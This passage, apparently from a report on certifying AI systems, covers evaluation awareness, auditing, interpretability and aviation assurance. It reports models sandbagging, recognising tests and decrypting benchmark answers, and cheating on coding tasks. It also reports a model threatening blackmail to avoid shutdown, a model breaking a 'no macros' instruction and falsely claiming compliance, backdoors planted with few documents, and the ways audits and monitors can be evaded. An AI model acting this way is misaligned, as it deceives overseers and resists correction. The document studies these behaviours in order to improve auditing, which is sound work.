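Tests of ability are open to the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the test's answers. That would make a model look more able than it is. The opposite is *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*,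 Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as a possibility, and one possible motive is to improve the model's chances of release.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A high rate of evaluation awareness would matter little if a model behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic asks Claude to do this, but cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a score that awareness made 20 points too good needs the opposite correction from one that it made 20 points too bad.

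Models can behave worse in a test than in real use. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied respected warnings less often in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is probably because models guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Some took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore it. Runs in which the model guessed the true purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it guessed prompt injection.

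Some other difference between the runs could explain these figures, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose or a wrong one moved their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models, since those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

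Fable 5.2 seems to react in the more familiar way, cheating less when told that its behaviour is being measured. peralice added one line to a programming task on which the model often cheated, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The exact numbers are tentative, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and tested only the most telling change from an earlier post. The result also conflicts with the OpenAI experiment less than it seems to, because the added line tells the model that its conduct is being examined and so hints at the purpose of the test.

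Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, draws the harsher conclusion that an audit would probably miss even a model that consistently worked against its developers, if models often detect audits and can plan around them without leaving traces in their reasoning. Its researchers propose measuring the abilities that evasion requires, such as noticing what a monitor looks for, and placing less trust in audits that find no problems as those abilities grow.

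AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. Both trends would make counts of how often models mention being tested less reliable as a measure of awareness, because a model that stopped mentioning tests might still notice them.

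### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. Ivanov designed a set of tests called LURE for this purpose and reports that they were indistinguishable from records of real use. That result may not hold for newer models. OpenAI finds that better models detect inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and suspiciously convenient obstacles, so a new model may identify a test environment that its predecessor did not. Evaluators therefore need to recheck realism with every new model.

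Developers can also build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For programming agents, another language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the original files and a log of what the tools originally returned. The task is real, but mistakes in the simulated results can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

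Tests based on known incidents have the best evidence so far that better results mean safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI paused the internal use of a model built for long tasks after it behaved unsafely, then turned the failures into tests. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in real use. Other evaluations usually lack such evidence, but here it covers only failures that have already happened.

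Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. In one simulated scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that when Anthropic's researchers switched off internal patterns associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes made the threat. Its earlier good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test. The intervention might also have had other effects on the model, so the result doesn't reliably show how often it would threaten blackmail in real use.

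Observing models in real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios but, like any service record, captures only the failures that somebody notices. For example, OpenAI's monitors did not flag GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research as misalignment, but the researchers who used the model noticed it. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents observers from seeing what the model would have done next.

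### What a clean result supports

Suppose auditors run 2,300 sessions and never find the target hiding the fact that records are missing. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than 3 in 2,300 sessions of this kind, or about 0.13%. This assumes that the sessions are independent and that the judge misses no cases. If the sessions come from 1,150 scenarios, each run twice with nearly always the same result, the limit is closer to 0.26%.

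The limit covers only situations like those in the sample. Let c be the share of real use that resembles them, and n the number of clean sessions. The rate in real use, p, then satisfies

p ≤ c × 3/n + (1 − c)

because the audit provides no information about the remainder, where the model might in principle always misbehave. With c at 95% and n at 2,300, the limit is about 5.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the 5% of use that nobody sampled. Running more sessions of the same kind would barely lower it, whereas writing scenarios for the missing situations would. In practice, the true rate is probably far below the limit, especially if the auditor chose harder situations than users do, but that is a judgement about the scenarios and not a result of the audit.

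Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. If it influenced the target's choices in 43% of the sessions, as in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a cautious auditor would count only the other 1,311, which raises the limit from 0.13% to 0.23%. The remaining sessions are also unlikely to be a fair sample. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that clear cases of awareness in the audit of Mythos Preview appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios. Excluding such sessions would remove evidence about situations where misconduct would do the most damage.

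An accurate report of a clean audit would therefore give the model's version, instructions and tools, the kinds of scenario, the number of sessions, the judge's measured error rate and the share of sessions with signs of test awareness. If the clinic later gives the same model access to its payment system, the earlier limit on how often the model hides missing records still holds in the situations the auditors sampled, but it does not cover how the model might use the payment system.

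## Interpretability and trials of audits on planted hazards

A behavioural audit covers only the situations that auditors sample. An engineer who understands how a valve works can predict what it will do at a pressure nobody has tested, and design reviews rely on that kind of understanding. Reviewers of a trained network can't get it from the architecture diagram, which leaves out the weights. Interpretability attempts to provide it by explaining a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

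A language model computes a list of numbers, often thousands, at each layer for every fragment of text it processes. Researchers call this list an activation, written h below. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and internal activity. White-box access makes it easy to record every activation exactly, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

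### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a model's activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average its activity, which comes to (0.8, 0, 0.35). They can then score any new activation by how strongly it points in that direction:

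score = 0.8h₁ + 0h₂ + 0.35h₃

The activation (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.665, and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first counts as a cat. In practice, researchers usually also collect texts without cats and choose the multipliers that best separate the two groups.

A certifier could use a probe to check whether a clinic's assistant internally represents that records are missing when it replies that they are complete. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every request. But someone has to think of a hazard and collect examples of it before training a probe, so probes don't help with hazards that nobody has listed.

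In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes need carefully chosen data. If every example of concealment comes from a clinic and every honest example comes from a bank, the probe may learn to detect clinics. It would then raise false alarms about honest clinics and miss dishonest banks.

They also warn that probes detect correlations, which the model may not use. In the "exclusive or" network, for example, the hidden unit h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so a probe on h₂ would detect that case perfectly. If someone changed the output formula from h₁ − 2h₂ to h₁, the probe would work just as well, even though h₂ would no longer affect the answer.

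Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate classifier in *MECHAUDIT-40*. It uses the activity of many layers just before the model starts to answer to look for signs of an attack, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. They tried 40 attack methods on five open models. The classifier caught 81.1% of attacks by methods absent from its training data and raised false alarms on 0.70% of harmless requests.

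Even that false alarm rate would be a burden in deployment. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then among a million requests the classifier would catch 81 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only one alert in 87 would be real. The simulated attackers also didn't try to evade the classifier. Guo and colleagues add that an alert doesn't show that an attack succeeded or that anyone has tampered with the weights. The classifier could be a useful safeguard in operation, but a lack of alerts wouldn't show that the model is sound.

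### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers once hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but in early studies neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the alternative: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such combinations, known as features, without labelled examples. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

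ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, which can't be negative. The constant b is the same for every activation. There are usually many more features than neurons. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance penalises inaccurate copies. The sum penalises the use of features, so most of them are zero for any one activation. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

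Suppose a text about a cat on a chair produces the activation (2, 1, 1). This is "cat" (1, 1, 0) plus "chair" (1, 0, 1), with no "bread", even though all three neurons are active. But the autoencoder might instead learn a single feature for cats on chairs, which would lower the penalty from about 2.8λ (two arrows of length √2) to 2.4λ (one arrow of length √6). So the features depend partly on the autoencoder's size and training data, not only on the model. Teams that mapped the same model have reported different features.

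Features appeal to certifiers because they might reveal a hazard nobody had thought of. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most, and the names can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature labelled "God" that could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. An auditor who trusted such a label would raise false alarms. The autoencoder may also never form a feature for a rare concept, because learning a concept that appears in only one activation in ten million hardly lowers the average loss.

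By 2025, many researchers were disappointed with these maps, which generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Some have returned to studying single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this important work but warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier one of 1.7%, and that interpretability is not about to be solved. Even an accurate list of every neuron's job wouldn't show how the neurons work together.

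Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This could be useful when a maker wants approval for a modified version of a model. They also found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do.

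They also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model could therefore fail a test of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge and still contain the answers. A certifier who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that nobody could recover them.

### Interventions

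In an intervention, researchers change part of a model's activity and observe the effect on the output. This resembles failure mode and effects analysis. Setting h₂ to zero in the "exclusive or" network leaves three of the four answers unchanged but changes the answer for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. The test shows that h₂ corrects the output when both inputs are 1, which a probe could not establish.

With language models, researchers often add a pattern, a technique called steering. To steer a model towards honesty, they can record its activity on honest and dishonest replies and subtract one average from the other. They then add the difference, v, to the model's activity as it runs:

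h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. Interventions can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 threatened blackmail only after researchers suppressed patterns linked to fiction.

An intervention can give a certifier good evidence that a suspected mechanism influences a behaviour. But a strong intervention can cause false alarms by putting a model into a state it would never reach in use. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. Interventions can also miss a real mechanism if the model carries the same information in several places and researchers change only one.

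### Translating activity into text

A newer method produces descriptions that people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it, z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation, giving R(z). Training minimises the average of

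‖h − R(z)‖²

An accurate reconstruction means that the description contains much of the information in the activation.

This formula does not require the description to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a code that only the reconstructor can interpret, and in some early runs the text did become garbled. The team therefore trains both copies on ordinary summaries first. In the finished system, translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

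The team measures accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their systems score 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation, and a hazard could be in the missing part.

The method has also helped explain faults that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt was in English but the reply was still in the original language.

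In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

Researchers can check a description of a model's internal activity by editing it and using the result to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

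In a stricter check, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but separate instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model was much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

The main source of false alarms is invented detail. One description of the rabbit poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch such mistakes by rereading the input, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes and claims that recur across neighbouring fragments of text more than specific details.

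The method also misses things. In a blackmail test, the researchers sampled 50 of the several thousand text fragments in each response. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared less often in these samples than in its own written reasoning. Reading every fragment would take a lot of computation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the system writes hundreds of fragments to describe each activation. At 300 per activation, describing a transcript of 5,000 fragments would take 1.5 million fragments.

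A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. This makes it easier to direct, but the question can suggest an answer. In the team's tests, simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10%.

### From complete explanation to usable tools

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Success would have made something close to a full design review possible again. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was finding it practical to translate the model's activity into text.

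Lindsey also argues that safety work needs these tools now. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more of what matters. Investigating incidents also often depends on knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted. Tools that translate activity are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

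Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

The two teams' decisions are sensible, but they give up the part of the original goal that would have helped certifiers most, a complete explanation that could show a hazard is absent. A partial explanation can only reveal a hazard that is present. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". The value of such a negative result depends on how often the tools miss hazards that are present, which researchers can measure only on models whose hazards they already know.

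### A model with a planted objective

A planted hazard is a harmful tendency that researchers deliberately train into a test model to see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known trial, which they described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.)

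Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the objective in two stages. The model first learned from documents about an invented study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

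Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three discovered the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts to the model.

The winners could both inspect the model's internal activity and search documents that described its flaw. With only four teams, the trial can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though the result is often taken as a victory for white-box auditing.

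### Automated auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate tool for finding incriminating data.

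Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran their own version, in which the interpretability tools were trained only on general text. An agent won if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the text-translation tool won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

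This is a clear improvement, but at 13% per attempt, an auditor would still need 22 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and would then have to recognise the correct report among the 22. The researchers had also chosen which layer to study because earlier work had located reward-model bias there. At a later layer, the descriptions never mentioned reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown hazard wouldn't know which layer to choose.

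Simple text search also did surprisingly well. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents with all of the training data did worse because they mostly searched material from later stages. This suggests that certifiers should ask for the training data and have auditors search every part of it.

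### AuditBench

Testing a method on a single planted hazard can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations about AI safety, cheating on impossible programming tests, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

All the main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

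The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each model was audited 16 times in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Three of the additional tools change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the "many prompts" versions, another model writes varied inputs and runs them all.

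| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling, many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
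| Text completion, many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the weaker training in concealment. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training in concealment, they averaged between 3 and 4 points worse than chat alone. The sparse autoencoder and a tool that reads the model's intermediate predictions helped little on any type of model.

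Results vary widely between cases. In one, the model expressed scepticism whenever a user discussed specific laws on AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to regulation and then asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 when it used text completion with many prompts.

Another hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped to find it. When the agent had the models write users' messages, they wrote some in which the user claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two models with weaker concealment.

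Some tools' low scores reflect the agent's skill as much as the tools' quality. On the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents that could use text completion one prompt at a time did not use it in two thirds of their attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as agents improve.

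The trial also doesn't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model, which matters to certifiers, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew this. Even a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses, so someone would still have to test each guess.

### Does access to the weights help?

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors with the weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study internal activity, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code and data.

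AuditBench seems to weaken the case for white-box access, since well-organised questioning beat every white-box tool overall. But it tested only some of the uses Casper and colleagues had in mind, and compared tools used one at a time. An auditor with the weights can still question the model, so wider access does harm only if it distracts from better methods. This happened in AuditBench when agents followed false leads from models steered towards honesty.

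The term "black-box" also covers very different levels of access. The three best tools don't need the model's weights, but the auditor has to control the start of the model's reply or the format of the conversation. An ordinary chat service may allow neither, so a certifier who granted "black-box access" through a public website could prevent auditors from using these tools.

Questioning may also work better for some hazards than for others. If a model flatters every user, an auditor will notice after enough conversations. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in a separate trial, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025).

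The evidence therefore supports giving auditors full access and letting them begin with organised questioning. They can turn to white-box tools when questioning raises a suspicion that needs explaining, or when the hazard would not show in the answers.

### Are planted hazards like natural ones?

All of these trials used hazards that researchers planted, and natural hazards may be easier or harder to find. In AuditBench, success depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

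Planted hazards are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with a small amount of narrow training, which, according to work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, changes only a small and readable part of a model's activity. A natural hazard might arise gradually from many parts of the training data. In the trial by Marks and colleagues, documents in the training data explained the planted objective, but training data rarely describes a natural flaw. Auditors in a trial also know that there is something to find.

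Other differences make planted hazards harder to find. The AuditBench models were specifically trained to conceal their planted behaviour, whereas a fault such as replying in Russian is easy to see. The scoring may also understate what auditors achieve, because it counted only the planted behaviour. An agent that discovered a real flaw in the original Llama model would get no credit.

Some real hazards will be planted deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of various sizes. They also describe backdoors that require several triggers at once, such as American-style code and the name of a particular company. Developers testing such a model would be unlikely to supply all the triggers by chance. Most AuditBench behaviours are much easier to trigger, so its success rates may overstate how often audits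 would catch a deliberate attack.

By tracing faults in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, researchers showed that interpretability can help with hazards that were not planted. But they chose which successes to report, and nobody knows how many similar faults the same tools missed.

The uncertainty affects how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden hazard, and the auditor never accuses a sound model. If the audit would find such a hazard 58% of the time, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to

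(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models, a clean audit lowers a 10% estimated chance of a hazard only to about 8%. The detection rate for natural hazards is unknown, so a certifier can't yet say how far a clean audit should lower that estimate.

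## How the evidence is combined into an approval

Testing, proof, behavioural evaluation and interpretability all leave gaps, so an authority has to combine them to approve a learned system. Aviation has gone furthest in working out how to do this. When a network is not simple, conventional or familiar, aviation regulators want to know whether the maker controlled every step that shaped the weights, and whether something simpler will catch the network's mistakes.

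### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance extends development assurance to trained systems. The maker plans and checks data collection and training as carefully as it checks requirements and code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, in two projects between 2019 and 2021.

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to a finished part and back up through tests. The W adds a second V in the middle for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe these steps:

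1. Engineers write requirements for the system and assign some of them to the network.
2. They collect, label and process data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose performance measures, candidate architectures and a computing environment.
4. They train networks, compare them on the validation set and keep the best.
5. They run that one network on the test set, to estimate how it will do on new inputs and to find failures for the safety assessment.
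6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one that trained it.
7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. They check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the whole system against its requirements.

Step 8 could reveal a shortage of wet runways in a landing aid's training images, but only if the requirements mention them.

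Step 5 is also easy to get wrong. Suppose 20 networks would each get 95% of all possible images right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of 200 images, the best of them will typically score about 98%. Engineers who choose the network with the highest test score and treat that score as its accuracy will therefore overestimate how accurate it is. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of the test set needs careful control.

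A retrained network has to go through most of the steps again, unless the authority has approved the retraining procedure in advance, as the FDA can for medical devices.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA sorts AI applications into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 a person and the system work as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation. EASA's non-binding concept paper on the first two levels sets out the objectives that makers should expect to meet and a method for adjusting them to the risk.

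In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist people or work with them. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety and prepare for wider use of AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. It plans a second proposal that applies the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In June it also extended the concept paper to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, so the most autonomous systems now have guidance but no proposed specifications.

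Makers also need an accepted way to show that they comply. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, due by 31 December.

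The group plans to publish a reinforcement learning gap analysis, a report on use cases and other supporting information by June 2027. The first edition will therefore probably not settle how to assure reinforcement learning systems, and makers may have to apply it for some months without this supporting information.

### What counts as evidence

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, list evidence for networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The maker has to support two claims: that the component does its part of the aircraft's functions correctly, and that it does not cause or contribute to a failure condition. The minimum evidence covers:

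- requirements, including safety limits and operating conditions;
- the choice of model and learning algorithm, and the model's complexity;
- performance during training, after training and after conversion for the aircraft's computer;
- the conversion itself;
- integration into the component and then the aircraft;
- verification of all of these.

Agogino and colleagues do not say how much of this evidence is enough for a given severity. The three traditional criteria helped answer that question for ordinary systems, so the list only partly replaces them.

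Tracing requirements is a familiar difficulty. Another is that measures of a network's performance, which are usually averages, don't translate easily into safety objectives.

The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, released in June 2026, covers work from 2021 to 2024 on methods for verification and for managing risk during operation. It concludes that safety-critical use of AI still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and it recommends new AI-specific standards.

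Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, organise the evidence differently. The team, from GE, worked under FAA sponsorship, though its report is not FAA policy. It builds its argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit:

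- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system that the specification doesn't call for is harmless.

Innocuity is probably the hardest property to show for a network. A reviewer can find an unneeded function in ordinary code and remove it, but nobody can identify the weights that the specification doesn't require.

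### Simple monitors around complex networks

Even if a network isn't simple, engineers can put it inside a system whose safety depends on simpler parts. When a monitor detects danger, a switch transfers control to a fallback. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. A separate navigation receiver gives the monitor the aircraft's distance from the centre line, d, and the speed at which it is drifting away, u. The fallback needs t seconds to stop the drift, and the aircraft must stay within L metres of the centre line. The monitor switches to the fallback when

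d + ut ≥ L

If L is 15 metres, t is 2 seconds and u is 3 metres per second, it switches at 9 metres. Engineers can verify this rule thoroughly, and it does not depend on the network's weights. But the arrangement works only under certain conditions:

- A simple rule can recognise every dangerous situation.
- The monitor has its own source of information.
- It acts while the fallback can still succeed.
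- The fallback is safe in every situation where it might take over.
- False alarms are rare enough for the system to be useful.
- The monitor, switch and fallback meet the standard required of the whole system.

A drift of 8 metres per second would break the third condition. The aircraft would move 16 metres before the fallback could stop it, so even switching at the centre line would be too late.

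In collision avoidance, engineers can also correct the network's known mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied this approach on two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. They compared each network with the original table at every entry and stored the entries that the network got wrong. The system checks this small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. A network that gets 97% of the entries right leaves 3% to store. The combined systems took up less than a tenth of the original space in one case and nearly a thousandth in the other, and gave the correct advisory at every entry.

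The guarantee covers only the table's entries, while real encounters nearly always fall between them. An earlier version of the method used a verifier to also cover the regions between entries, but only for a reduced set of situations. The full tables for systems in this family are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study. Still, the method is a good way to make a complex component part of a checkable system, and it is possible because engineers already have a complete table of right answers.

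There is no such table for a network that interprets images, and often no simple rule either. A rule that could determine from any photograph whether the network had misread a sign would make the network unnecessary. The same is true of a language model's medical advice. A simple filter can block a dose above a fixed limit, but it cannot detect a normal dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

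The GE team's hypothetical runway alignment system has three cameras, each feeding its own network, and a flight computer that combines the three results. A filter in front of each network rejects unfamiliar images, so the network can give no answer instead of a wrong one. But Paul and colleagues rate both the complete loss of steering information and misleading information as catastrophic, so it is not safe for all three filters to reject their images at once.

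The cameras can also fail together. The example network learned from images of one simulated runway, and its average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in daytime conditions.

### One sign detector in three uses

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center built a smaller example, a network that detects airport signs from a taxiing aircraft, and considered three uses for it. Aviation software is assigned an assurance level based on how severe the effects of a failure would be, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The same network could need level D, C, or even B or A, depending on what the aircraft does with its output.

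The network receives a 128-by-128-pixel image, draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction or as information. Separate software then reads the text. The team used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 frames from videos of real taxiing. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test, and the requirement was 95%. The team concluded that a maker could meet all the level D objectives.

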